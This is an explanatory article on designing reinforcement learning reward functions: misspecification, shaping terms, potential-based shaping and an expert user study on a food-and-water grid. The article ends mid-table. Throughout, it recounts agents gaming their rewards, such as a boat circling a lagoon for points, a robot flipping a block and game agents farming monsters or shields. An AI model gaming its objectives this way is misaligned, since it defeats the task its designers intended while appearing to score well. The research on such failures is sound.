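# How reliable hand-designed reward functions are, and how their flaws are found

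## What a reward function is and what it would mean for one to be reliable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward, the sum of the numbers it receives after each step. The reward function is the rule that computes each reward from what has just happened. For a few tasks, such as winning at chess, the rule is obvious. For most others, a person has to design it, usually as a few lines of code, and what the agent learns to do depends on how well that code describes the task the person had in mind.

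### Agent, policy and return

DoorKey, a small test task that researchers often use, illustrates the basic terms. A wall divides a square grid into two rooms. The agent must pick up a key, unlock the door in the wall and walk to a goal square on the other side. The *state* is everything that matters for what happens next: where the agent stands and which way it faces, where the key lies, and whether the door is open. The *actions* are turning, stepping forward, picking something up, putting it down and operating the door. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting position until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps. The starting positions of the wall, key and agent vary between episodes, and each arrangement is a *configuration* of the task.

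What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward after step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, every reward counts in full. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 on the 30th step adds about 0.75 to the return, and the same reward on the 100th step adds about 0.37, so the agent gets a higher return by earning it sooner. Because chance affects the starting position and the course of an episode, the goal of training is the highest average return.

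The discount factor is formally part of the task. But Booth, Knox and colleagues point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that in practice people choose it to make training work, much as they choose the learning rate. It is therefore sensible to count it as part of the *learner*, meaning the training algorithm and all its settings.

### The reward and the task metric

For anyone who wants DoorKey solved, the measure that matters is the *task metric*, which is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal. An agent can get a high return and still do very badly on this metric. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a reward function for an 8-by-8 DoorKey grid that gave 0.02 for every step forward. A language model wrote that function, though a person could easily have done the same. The trained agent accumulated reward by walking in circles and solved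 the task about 5% of the time.

Some made-up but plausible numbers show why the agent goes in circles. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, each step forward gives 0.02, and an episode otherwise lasts 500 steps. An agent that solves the task in 30 steps, 20 of them forward, collects 1 + 20 × 0.02 = 1.4. An agent that paces around the first room, stepping forward three times out of four, collects 375 × 0.02 = 7.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gap narrows to roughly 1.5 for pacing and 1.1 for solving the task. The reward for a single forward step is negligible beside the goal reward, but the pacing agent collects it 375 times.

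Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, trace a standard piece of advice on reward design through the main textbook on artificial intelligence, by Russell and Norvig, and the main one on reinforcement learning. They summarize it as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." For example, a chess program should be rewarded for winning. If it is also rewarded for capturing pieces, it may learn to capture them even when that loses the game.

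### Why designers reward more than the outcome

The advice to reward only the outcome is sound, but designers routinely ignore it because such a reward is usually *sparse*, meaning that it hardly ever changes during an episode. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines reward density as the fraction of all possible state transitions that give more than the usual base reward, which is typically zero. A task has sparse rewards when this density is above zero but far below one. A *dense* reward gives informative feedback at most steps.

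An untrained agent acts more or less at random. If random behaviour never reaches the goal, a sparse reward is the same number at every step and the agent has nothing to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) gives an example in which the state is a string of *n* bits, each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 at every step until the string matches a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, and beyond that length an ordinary algorithm will never receive any reward other than −1. In the experiment, DQN, a standard deep learning algorithm, could solve the task only up to 13 bits.

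The theoretical paper *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) attributes slow learning more to the size of the target than to the delay of the reward. It analyses an agent that learns where to stop and gets appreciable reward only near a target point. Learning converges exponentially fast once the agent's stopping point is close to the target. While the stopping point is far away, the reward signal is exponentially small and learning is very slow. The speed of learning is governed by the "hitting probability", which is small when the agent gets little informative reward.

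The same kind of reward can be adequate on one task and useless on another, depending partly on what the agent can already do. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training video-generating models on visual puzzles with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. On mazes, where the model already succeeded 66.1% of the time, 1,000 training steps raised success to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle about joining matching dots, success rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%. These results fit the argument in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* that sparsity alone is a poor guide to how hard a task is.

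Faced with a reward that teaches nothing, designers add *shaping terms*, which pay for a way of doing the task: moving towards the key, say, or keeping a robot's arm close to the object. Driving invites this especially, as Knox and colleagues observe, since a trip may last an hour and much of its value only becomes clear at the end. (One restricted form of shaping, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but most shaping in practice does not take that form.) The usual result is a weighted sum:

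$$R = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_k f_k$$

Each $f$ measures something about the step just taken, and each $w$ sets how much that measurement counts. The reward for the simulated car in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has six such terms, including the car's progress and its distance from obstacles and from other vehicles.

The weights are hard to choose. *RDA* (2026) warns that a robot may throw an object to its destination if the reward depends mainly on the object getting there. A penalty for rough handling might prevent this, but if the penalty is too large, the robot might avoid touching the object at all. No formula gives the right balance, so designers guess, train an agent, watch it, change a weight or add a term, and train again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that the field jokingly calls this procedure "graduate student descent".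 Nearly all practitioners say they work this way.

The loop removes flaws, but it also fits the reward to the particular learner the designer used while adjusting it. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train longer with the final reward than with any draft, so the final run takes place under conditions nobody has tested.

### Two ways to fail

When a trained agent does not do its task, the reward may have failed in either of two quite different ways.

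It may be *misspecified*: the behaviour that earns the highest return is not the behaviour the designer wants. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give a formal version. Write $r$ for the reward that would express the designer's aims perfectly and $\hat r$ for the one the designer actually wrote. Let $\pi^*_r$ and $\pi^*_{\hat r}$ be the best policies under each, and let $J_r(\pi)$ be the average return of a policy as $r$ scores it. Then $\hat r$ is misspecified if

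$$J_r(\pi^*_{\hat r}) < J_r(\pi^*_r)$$

A reward function is misspecified if the policy that scores highest under it falls short of the best possible policy when both are judged by the true aims. This definition doesn't depend on how an agent learns, so a misspecified reward is wrong even for an agent that learns perfectly.

A reward may also be *hard to learn*, meaning that its highest-return behaviour is the right one but the learner never finds it. The bit-flipping task is a pure case, since matching the target quickly earns the most reward. *Hindsight Experience Replay* kept the outcome reward and changed the learner. After a failed attempt, the algorithm stores the episode a second time as if the string it ended on had been the target, so even failed attempts give the learner some successes to learn from. With that change, the same DQN algorithm solved strings of up to 50 bits.

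*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar distinction. Some objectives lead to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". The paper's imaginary office-cleaning robot, rewarded for not seeing any mess, can close its eyes, and more training will only reinforce this behavior. In other cases the objective is correct but the learning is inadequate, as when a robot that learned to clean offices does something dangerous on a factory floor.

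The distinction matters because fixing one problem can worsen the other. Longer training or better exploration may help when a reward is hard to learn, but when the reward is misspecified, they help the agent find the loophole sooner. Shaping terms can make a sparse reward learnable, but they can also make a correct reward misspecified.

Watching an agent fail is often not enough to tell whether the reward or the learning is at fault. *RDA* shows a simulated humanoid, trained on a human-designed reward, that reaches a box but doesn't deliver it. Standing by the box may yield more reward than carrying it, or carrying it may yield the most but the agent never discovered how to lift it. Comparing returns can distinguish these explanations. If the idle agent's return is higher than that of a successful delivery, the reward is misspecified and more training won't help. If it is lower, the agent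 has failed to learn a better behavior, although the reward may still have a loophole that no agent has found yet.

An agent's success at a task also doesn't prove that its reward function is sound. A weak learner can do the task under a misspecified reward because it never discovers the exploit, and the flaw appears when somebody trains a stronger agent. Booth and colleagues also found rewards that worked well with one training algorithm and badly with another on the same task.

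### How strong a claim

A reliable reward has to do more than produce one good agent. He and Dragan say a self-driving car's reward must encourage the right behaviour in any environment the car will meet in its lifetime. A DoorKey reward can be held to the same standard across every layout of the grid, with the added requirement that the result should still hold after a reasonable change of learner.

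People who doubt that hand-written rewards can meet this standard may be claiming any of three things, and the difference between them is large:

- **The first-draft claim.** Most hand-written rewards are flawed when their designers first write them.
- **The every-case claim.** No hand-written reward, even after revision, is likely to make the agent succeed in every configuration.
- **The impossibility claim.** No reward that succeeds in every configuration can exist.

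The evidence bears on the first two. The impossibility claim is false for toy tasks. In DoorKey, a discounted reward of 1 for reaching the goal makes the intended behaviour optimal in every solvable layout, and the grid is small enough for a planning program to compute that behaviour. The claim is harder to dismiss for agents in the physical world. Amodei and colleagues note that some sensor or circuit must compute the reward, and that an agent with enough freedom of action could tamper with it, so no physical implementation is perfectly faithful. They also note that when an agent sees only part of its surroundings, there is always, in theory, some reward over its actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective, but it is often too complicated to use. Experiments cannot settle the matter, because the failure of one reward does not show that every other reward would fail.

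A reward can be very likely to work in any given case and still be unlikely to work in every case. Suppose a reward has a 99% chance of working in each of 100 configurations. If the failures were independent, the chance that it works in all of them would be about 37%. This figure is only a rough guide, because one overlooked situation tends to cause failures in many similar layouts. He and Dragan think a lucky designer may find a suitable reward before the system goes into use, but that for many systems revision is "a never ending process" because the world keeps producing road layouts and traffic that nobody foresaw. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues hold that a person can rarely write a reward that captures everything they want, but conjecture that repeated training and editing can eventually produce a usable one. These views are compatible, because a usable reward may still fail in some cases.

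A designer may, however, have a lot of room for error on narrow tasks with few competing aims. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) tested rewards for simulated human arms that point at and track targets on a screen. In one task, with no penalty for muscular effort, any weight from 0.5 to 100 on the bonus for success gave 100% accuracy, and changing the weight on distance across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference. Adding the effort penalty made the balance between terms matter.

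### Why nobody tests every case

The direct way to settle whether a reward is reliable would be to train an agent for every combination of configuration, learner, and training length. Each combination would need several runs because training involves chance.

Booth and colleagues used a very small task, a grid on which the agent must find food and water, with 12 possible placements of the two. Training one agent with a modern deep learning algorithm took them between 3 and 11 minutes. Testing one reward function in all 12 placements, with three algorithms, three discount factors, two learning rates and ten repeats, would take 2,160 training runs, or between 4.5 and 16.5 days on a machine that does one run at a time. Testing different training lengths adds computing time, although copies of the agent saved during a long run can sometimes replace shorter runs. Any change to the reward function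 means repeating all the runs. The researchers tested all 5,196 of their candidate reward functions for this grid with a simple, fast algorithm. They judged it infeasible to test that many with the deep learning algorithms, so for those they used 107 other reward functions, which experts had written by hand during a user study.

Outside toy tasks, the first factor alone is unattainable. In He and Dragan's example, the configurations available to the developers of a self-driving car might be every scene in several million miles of recorded driving. Nobody has access beforehand to the scenes the car will meet after its release.

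Some tests of a reward function don't require training an agent. On a small grid, a planning algorithm can compute the highest-return policy directly, and Booth and colleagues used one to check whether a reward was right for each placement of food and water. Such a test doesn't have to be repeated for each learning algorithm and training length, but it shows only whether the reward is misspecified, not whether an agent would learn the right behaviour from it. For a humanoid robot or a car in traffic, the planning calculation is too large to carry out exactly.

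## How shaping terms change what the agent learns

A designer adds a shaping term to guide the agent toward the goal, but the agent receives it as reward like any other. If the shaping rewards along some route add up to more than the goal is worth, collecting them earns the highest return. The reward is then misspecified, even though each term looks reasonable. The same few flaws of this kind recur across unrelated tasks, and a corridor of five cells can show the best-known one.

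### Progress that pays more than once

The cells are numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in cell 0, can step forward or back, and ends the episode by reaching the goal in cell 4. There is no time limit, and the discount factor is 0.9. The designer gives a reward of 1 for each step forward, nothing for a step back, and a bonus of 1 for reaching the goal.

An agent that walks straight to the goal gets a return of

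$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 \times (1 + 1) \approx 4.17$$

An agent that walks to cell 3 and then steps back and forth for ever earns another 1 with every second step:

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + 0.9^6 + 0.9^8 + \dots \approx 6.16$$

The agent's choice in cell 3 shows why. Stepping into the goal earns 1 plus the bonus, while turning back earns 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, which is 0.9/(1 − 0.9²), or about 4.74. Stepping into the goal is therefore better only if the bonus exceeds about 3.74, and adding cells to the corridor doesn't change that threshold.

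The size of bonus needed depends on the discount factor γ, because the bonus must exceed γ/(1 − γ²) − 1. At γ = 0.99 that minimum is almost 49, while below about 0.78 the original bonus of 1 is large enough. A designer who raises γ so that a distant goal counts for more can therefore make the reward misspecified without changing its code.

A time limit only partly fixes this problem. From cell 3, finishing at once earns 2, but one extra lap before finishing earns 0.9 + 0.9² × 2 = 2.52. An agent that can tell how many steps remain therefore earns the most by repeating laps beside the goal and stepping in at the last moment.

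Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, found the same loop on a larger scale. They wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It earned reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

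In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the bicycle's problem to a short chain of states without discounting. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step in the right direction gives an extra 3. A step forward therefore gives a net reward of 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. If it repeats this enough times, it collects more than the 100 it would get for reaching the goal.

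The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progressing around it. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its average score was 20% higher than human players' scores.

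Nobody could have found this flaw by reading the scoring rule alone, because it depends on where the targets are and on the fact that they reappear. According to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about machine learning systems that surprised their makers, the boat would probably not have circled forever if the layout had been slightly different or had no lagoon. A reward that is adequate on one track might be useless on another, which is one reason that success in a few configurations is weak evidence about the rest.

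Another case in the collection comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a 2019 benchmark in which a team of agents fights small battles. Its designers rewarded damage to the enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units regrow their shields, and the agents learned to let the shields recover and damage them again instead of killing the units. A bonus for picking up the key in DoorKey would have the same defect, since the agent can put the key down and pick it up again.

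### Pay that depends on how long the episode lasts

An agent doesn't need a loop to profit from delay if the reward pays it for each step regardless of what it does. Robot designers might add such a term to discourage falling over. Suppose the agent gets $c$ per step and a bonus $B$ for finishing. When it stands one step from the goal, finishing earns $c + B$, and never finishing earns $c/(1-\gamma)$. Finishing is better only if

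$$B > \frac{c\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 0.02 per step, the goal reward has to exceed 1.98, so 1 is too small.

Replacing the per-step reward with a penalty produces the opposite problem. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, a delivery takes 20 steps and adds a reward of 10, and a fall ends the episode. Without discounting, the delivery returns −10 and falling on the first step returns −1, so the best policy is to fall immediately.

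Adding the same constant $c$ to every reward can change which policy is best if the task has end states, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A policy that finishes early collects the constant fewer times than one that finishes late. In a task that never ends, the constant makes no difference, because every policy collects the same extra amount, $c/(1-\gamma)$.

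### A measure that parts from the outcome

Sometimes the agent does what the reward describes, and does it only once, but the description is too loose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 experiment in which a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. That face is high when the red block sits on the blue one, but also when the red block lies upside down on the table. Turning the block over is much easier than picking it up and placing it, so the agent turned it over.

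A tighter description would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are obvious once someone has seen the flipped block, but Krakovna and colleagues note that a designer can easily miss one. Missing either lets some wrong outcomes score as well as the right one.

In other tasks, the measure tracks progress at first and then stops doing so. In the dungeon game NetHack, the real objective is to fetch an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface. This happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for it learns nothing. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. For a beginner, these go along with progress. But Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents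 stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over, which raised their score without bringing them closer to the amulet. This is usually called Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that a stronger learner is more likely to find a way to earn reward without achieving the intended outcome. Learners have become much stronger since the bicycle, boat and block cases, so if this argument is right, mistakes in a reward function are now more likely to be exploited.

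### A means rewarded as an end

Most of these rewards are given for things that are useful only as means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state task to examine how much confusion between means and ends it takes to do serious harm.

The agent gets 0 per step in the *common state*, −1 in the *instrumental goal* (the means), and a large reward *M* in the *terminal goal* (the end). At each step it chooses to move or to stay. A move out of the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε, so the agent usually waits there a long time. At the means, it can stay for as long as it likes or move to the end. From the end it drops straight back into the common state. The task never finishes, and the agent tries to maximize its average reward per step.

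With *M* = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends about 100 steps waiting, one step at the means, and one step at the end. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst possible average is −1, which an agent gets by going to the means and staying there.

Suppose the designer tries to encourage the agent by making the means worth *M*/20, which is 5, and leaves everything else correct. Staying at the means now earns 5 per step, while going round earns 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. The agent with the highest return under this reward therefore stays at the means forever, which is the worst possible result by the designer's real aims. With these numbers, any reward for the means above 0.99, about a hundredth of the reward for the end, is enough to cause this.

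The general result uses the *value* of a state, written $V_*$, which is how much reward the best policy will collect from that state onwards, compared with the average. The means has a low reward and a high value. A proxy reward $\hat r$ confuses reward $r$ with value to degree β if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed minimum degree of confusion, however slight, the proxy's best policy is the worst one by the true reward if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough. With *M* = 100 and ε = 0.01, the agent stays at the means once β reaches about 0.02, when the proxy is 98% true reward and 2% value.

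Rewarding the states that people regard as promising leads the agent through them only if passing through yields more reward than stopping. This answers a common defence of shaping, which is that the agent can be expected to visit those states in the order a person would, and so to finish the task in a recognisably human way. Marklund and colleagues name two features of a task that make stopping more rewarding. The agent cannot return often to the states with high reward, and it can return often to a state that has high value but poor reward. The corridor has much the same features, since the goal can give its reward only once and cell 3 is always available.

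The theorem covers only the three-state task, and *M* and ε can be chosen to make the damage as bad as possible. Marklund and colleagues also concede that real rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The result shows that a small error can be disastrous, but not how often it is. They do point to an example in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Researchers had trained an agent to play it with a reward learned from people's judgements, and the learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder. Marklund and colleagues note that the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and stopped any further reward.

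### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

There is a way to give hints without creating any of these incentives. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what form a shaping term has to take. The designer assigns every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, as a guess at how promising the state is. When the agent goes from *s* to *s′*, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

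$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Broadly, the agent earns something for moving to a more promising state and has to pay it back when it retreats. To see what this does to the return, add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

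The sum telescopes because the $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ that the agent gains on its first step cancels the $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ it loses on its second, and so on to the end. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The same holds if the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, because $\gamma^T$ then goes to zero. The agent's actions don't affect its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return from that state by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same.

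Klassen sets out the proof for single actions. Write $Q_*(s,a)$ for the highest return available after taking action *a* in state *s*. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which ties the return from one state to the return from the next:

$$Q_*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_*(s',a')\big]$$

Subtract Φ(*s*) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(*s′*) inside the brackets:

$$Q_*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q_*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

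This is again a Bellman equation, now for the shaped reward $R + F$, with $Q_* - \Phi$ in place of $Q_*$. Shaping therefore subtracts Φ(*s*) from the value of every action in state *s*, which leaves their ranking unchanged. A similar identity holds for policies that are not optimal, so a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original one.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, any change of another form may make the best policy worse, unless the designer can rely on further facts about the task. Some other shaping terms are still harmless. For example, the corridor's reward for forward steps does no harm once the bonus exceeds 3.74, but the designer has to calculate that threshold and recalculate it whenever the discount factor changes.

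In the repaired corridor, the bonus of 1 is the only ordinary reward, and potential-based shaping replaces the payment for forward steps. The goal's potential is zero. The table compares two choices of potential for the other cells. The first is the cell's number, and the second is the cell's value, meaning the return that the best policy would get from there with the bonus alone (0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 0 to 3).

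| | Original reward | Potential = cell number | Potential = value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Step from 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Step from 2 to 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Step from 3 to the goal | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Step back from 3 to 2 | 0 | −1.2 | −0.19 |
| Return for walking to the goal | 4.17 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Return for looping at cell 3 | 6.16 | 0 | −0.73 |

With either potential, walking to the goal yields 0.73 more than looping, the same margin as with the bonus alone. The agent now loses more reward than it gains on each lap between cells 2 and 3.

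The same method works for intermediate goals. Klassen's slides include an example from the 1999 paper in which an agent must collect numbered flags in order before going to the exit, and the potential rises with the number of flags collected. In DoorKey, a potential that is higher when the agent holds the key would reward picking up the key and take that reward back when the agent puts it down.

### Where the guarantee stops

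The condition on the final state is easy to get wrong. Müller and Kudenko stress that the potential must be zero at the end of every episode, including episodes that a time limit cuts short. Suppose the corridor has a limit of five steps, and the program sets the potential to zero at the goal but not when time runs out. If each cell's potential is its number, an agent in cell 3 at the limit keeps 0.9⁵ × 3, or about 1.77. Walking to the goal returns only 0.73, so the agent again earns more by not reaching it.

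The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn quickly, since it concerns only which policy is best in the end. Many algorithms keep updating an estimate of the return from each action in each state, called a Q-value, and start all the estimates at some arbitrary number. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping with a potential produces the same updates throughout training as adding the potential to those starting estimates and training without shaping. A poorly chosen potential can therefore delay learning in the same way as poor starting estimates.

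The cell-number column of the table contains such a guess. A learner whose estimates all start at zero receives −2 when it tries the step into the goal, but only −1.2 when it tries the step back, so for some time it will tend to avoid the goal. Müller and Kudenko derive that, to prevent this when estimates start at zero, potentials should lie between the reward for an ordinary step and the reward for the goal, which here are 0 and 1. The values in the right-hand column stay within that range but reach its edge.

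Shaping can penalize even a step toward the goal. In a longer corridor with the same cell-number potentials, the step from cell 10 to cell 11 gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1. The potential is so large here that discounting it takes away more than the step adds. Müller and Kudenko show that any potential that varies continuously has this defect somewhere.

They also tested the most informative potential, the true value of each state, on a 25-by-25 grid where the agent had to cross from one corner to the other. When the learner's starting value estimates were 1 or −1, it had still not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. With estimates of zero it learned fast but took much longer to become steady, and changing them by 0.01 removed that problem. The potential was perfect in every run, so whether it helped depended on the starting estimates, which are not part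 of the reward. Their remedy is to shift the potentials by a constant that compensates for those estimates. The shift cannot apply to end states, where the potential must stay at zero, so it is less useful when episodes are short or when it matters a great deal how they end.

A more basic limit is that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the ordinary reward even when that reward is flawed. If the CoastRunners researchers had added a potential for progress around the course, staying in the lagoon would still have been the best policy, because it was already best under the game's score. Similarly, a potential would not have removed the agent's incentive to flip the Lego block. Müller and Kudenko point out that potential-based shaping cannot give the agent a reason to end in the goal state if the ordinary reward doesn't provide one.

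### What researchers expect of a new reward

This theorem dates from 1999, but designers still write shaping terms that it doesn't cover. Knox and colleagues found shaping in many published rewards for autonomous driving. Dharna and colleagues write that most experienced developers and researchers have learned to assume that most reward functions contain loopholes an agent can exploit. They advise testing any new objective rigorously and repeatedly, and treating it as "untrusted even after extensive experimentation".

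That is a judgement rather than a measurement. The people who made it know the field well, and their collection draws on the work of more than 100 researchers. But they chose the 26 anecdotes because something surprising had happened, so the collection cannot show how many rewards worked as intended, and they report no survey to support the remark about experienced researchers. The collection is good evidence that loopholes turn up in many kinds of system and that capable people fail to foresee them. It supports the claim that first drafts are usually flawed more strongly than the claim that no revised reward will work in every case.

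Some of the flaws in the collection were easy to repair. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before. The agent quickly left the first room and went outdoors, but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new images. Whidden found the cause by studying the place where the agent had stopped. Raising the threshold for what counted as a new screen was enough to make the agent explore the rest of the map.

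## What happened when experts wrote rewards for a small task

To measure how often hand-written rewards are wrong, researchers need a task small enough to solve exactly, a task metric that nobody disputes, and people willing to be watched while they write rewards. Booth and colleagues ran such a study in 2023, using the food-and-water grid for which they had to limit the number of training runs.

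### The Hungry Thirsty grid

The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a 4 by 4 or 6 by 6 grid with walls between some cells. Food is in one corner and water in another, which gives 12 possible configurations. Each episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent can move, eat or drink. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and eating keeps hunger away for one step. Drinking at the water removes thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 on each later step.

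The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. The best policy is to go to the water when thirsty and otherwise go to the food and eat.

Each reward function in the study is a list of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, fed and not thirsty]

In this notation, the task metric is the sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives 1 whenever the agent has just eaten. All the algorithms available in the study could learn from it. The four numbers cannot depend on the agent's position, so nobody could reward steps towards the food, which was the mistake in the corridor example. A designer has much less room for error here than in most tasks.

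### Thirty experts with an hour each

The 30 participants came from four American research universities. To count as experts, they had to have done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth. Seventeen were doctoral students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were research master's students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. Each received $40, and those whose agents finished in the top ten got another $10.

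Participants chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They then trained an agent and looked at plots of the task metric, the return and the cells where the agent spent its time. They could change any of their choices and try again, and on average they tried 4.1 different rewards. Shortly before the hour was up, they submitted their best combination. The first 12 people struggled with the 6-by-6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 the smaller one.

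Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward within the past year. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error, as had the designers in all the driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed. Fifteen had borrowed from someone else's reward, while only ten had started from a performance objective for the task. Eighteen judged their rewards by watching the trained agent, and two by scoring example trajectories, which doesn't require training an agent. Seven had edited the reward to close a loophole they had seen an agent exploit, and 13 had edited it because the agent had stopped improving.

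### Testing a reward by solving the task exactly

To check the submitted rewards without training any agents, Booth and colleagues used a planning algorithm called *value iteration*. It starts with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly applies the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

until the values hardly change, in this case by less than 0.01. The best action in each state is then the one that achieves the maximum. A 4-by-4 grid with two yes-or-no conditions has only 64 states, so the calculation is quick.

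For each placement of food and water, the researchers solved the task twice, once with the sparse reward and a discount factor of 0.99, and once with the expert's reward and discount factor. They ran each policy for 100 episodes with the same random seed and compared the average task metric. The expert's reward was *valid* for a placement if the two averages matched, and it *encoded the task* if it was valid for all 12 placements.

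| Grid | Food and water closest | Valid | Food and water farthest | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 5 steps | 10 of 12 | 16 steps | 4 of 12 |
| 4 by 4 | 3 steps | 15 of 18 | 9 steps | 10 of 18 |
| Both | | 25 of 30 (83%) | | 14 of 30 (47%) |

Of the 30 experts, 16 submitted a reward that was misspecified in at least one configuration. They chose these rewards after an hour of revision, so the flaws were not limited to first drafts. The other 14 wrote a reward that encodes the task, so the claim that hand-designed rewards are flawed in every case is too strong for a task this small.

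The experts had little chance to notice the failures. The program picked a new placement of the food and water each time someone trained an agent and kept it throughout that agent's training. An expert who trained one agent on a reward therefore tested it in only one of the 12 placements. In 8 of the 12, the food and water are on neighbouring corners, where most rewards were valid.

The experts could have avoided the problem by submitting [0, 0, 1, 1], but 97% of them added shaping, which the task didn't need.

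### A reward that works at three steps and fails at nine

Participant P23, who used the 4-by-4 grid, submitted the reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. Its ranking of situations looks reasonable, with hungry and thirsty worst, fed and not thirsty best, and the other two in between. The reward is valid when food and water are on neighbouring corners, but when they are on opposite corners, the highest-return policy is to stay at the water and remain hungry.

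The reason is that an agent can collect 0.5 at every step by standing at the water and drinking. To earn more, it has to go to the food, and it may become thirsty again on the way. The chance of still not being thirsty after three steps is 0.9³, or about 0.73. After nine steps it is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so on most trips of that length the agent has to turn back without eating, earning −0.05 a step. If it arrives in time, it eats for ten steps on average before thirst returns, and then has to walk nine steps back.

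A rough calculation, which ignores discounting, gives the average result of one round trip from the water, including the trips that fail:

| Distance | Chance of arriving unthirsty | Average steps per trip | Average reward per trip | Reward per step | Reward per step at the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
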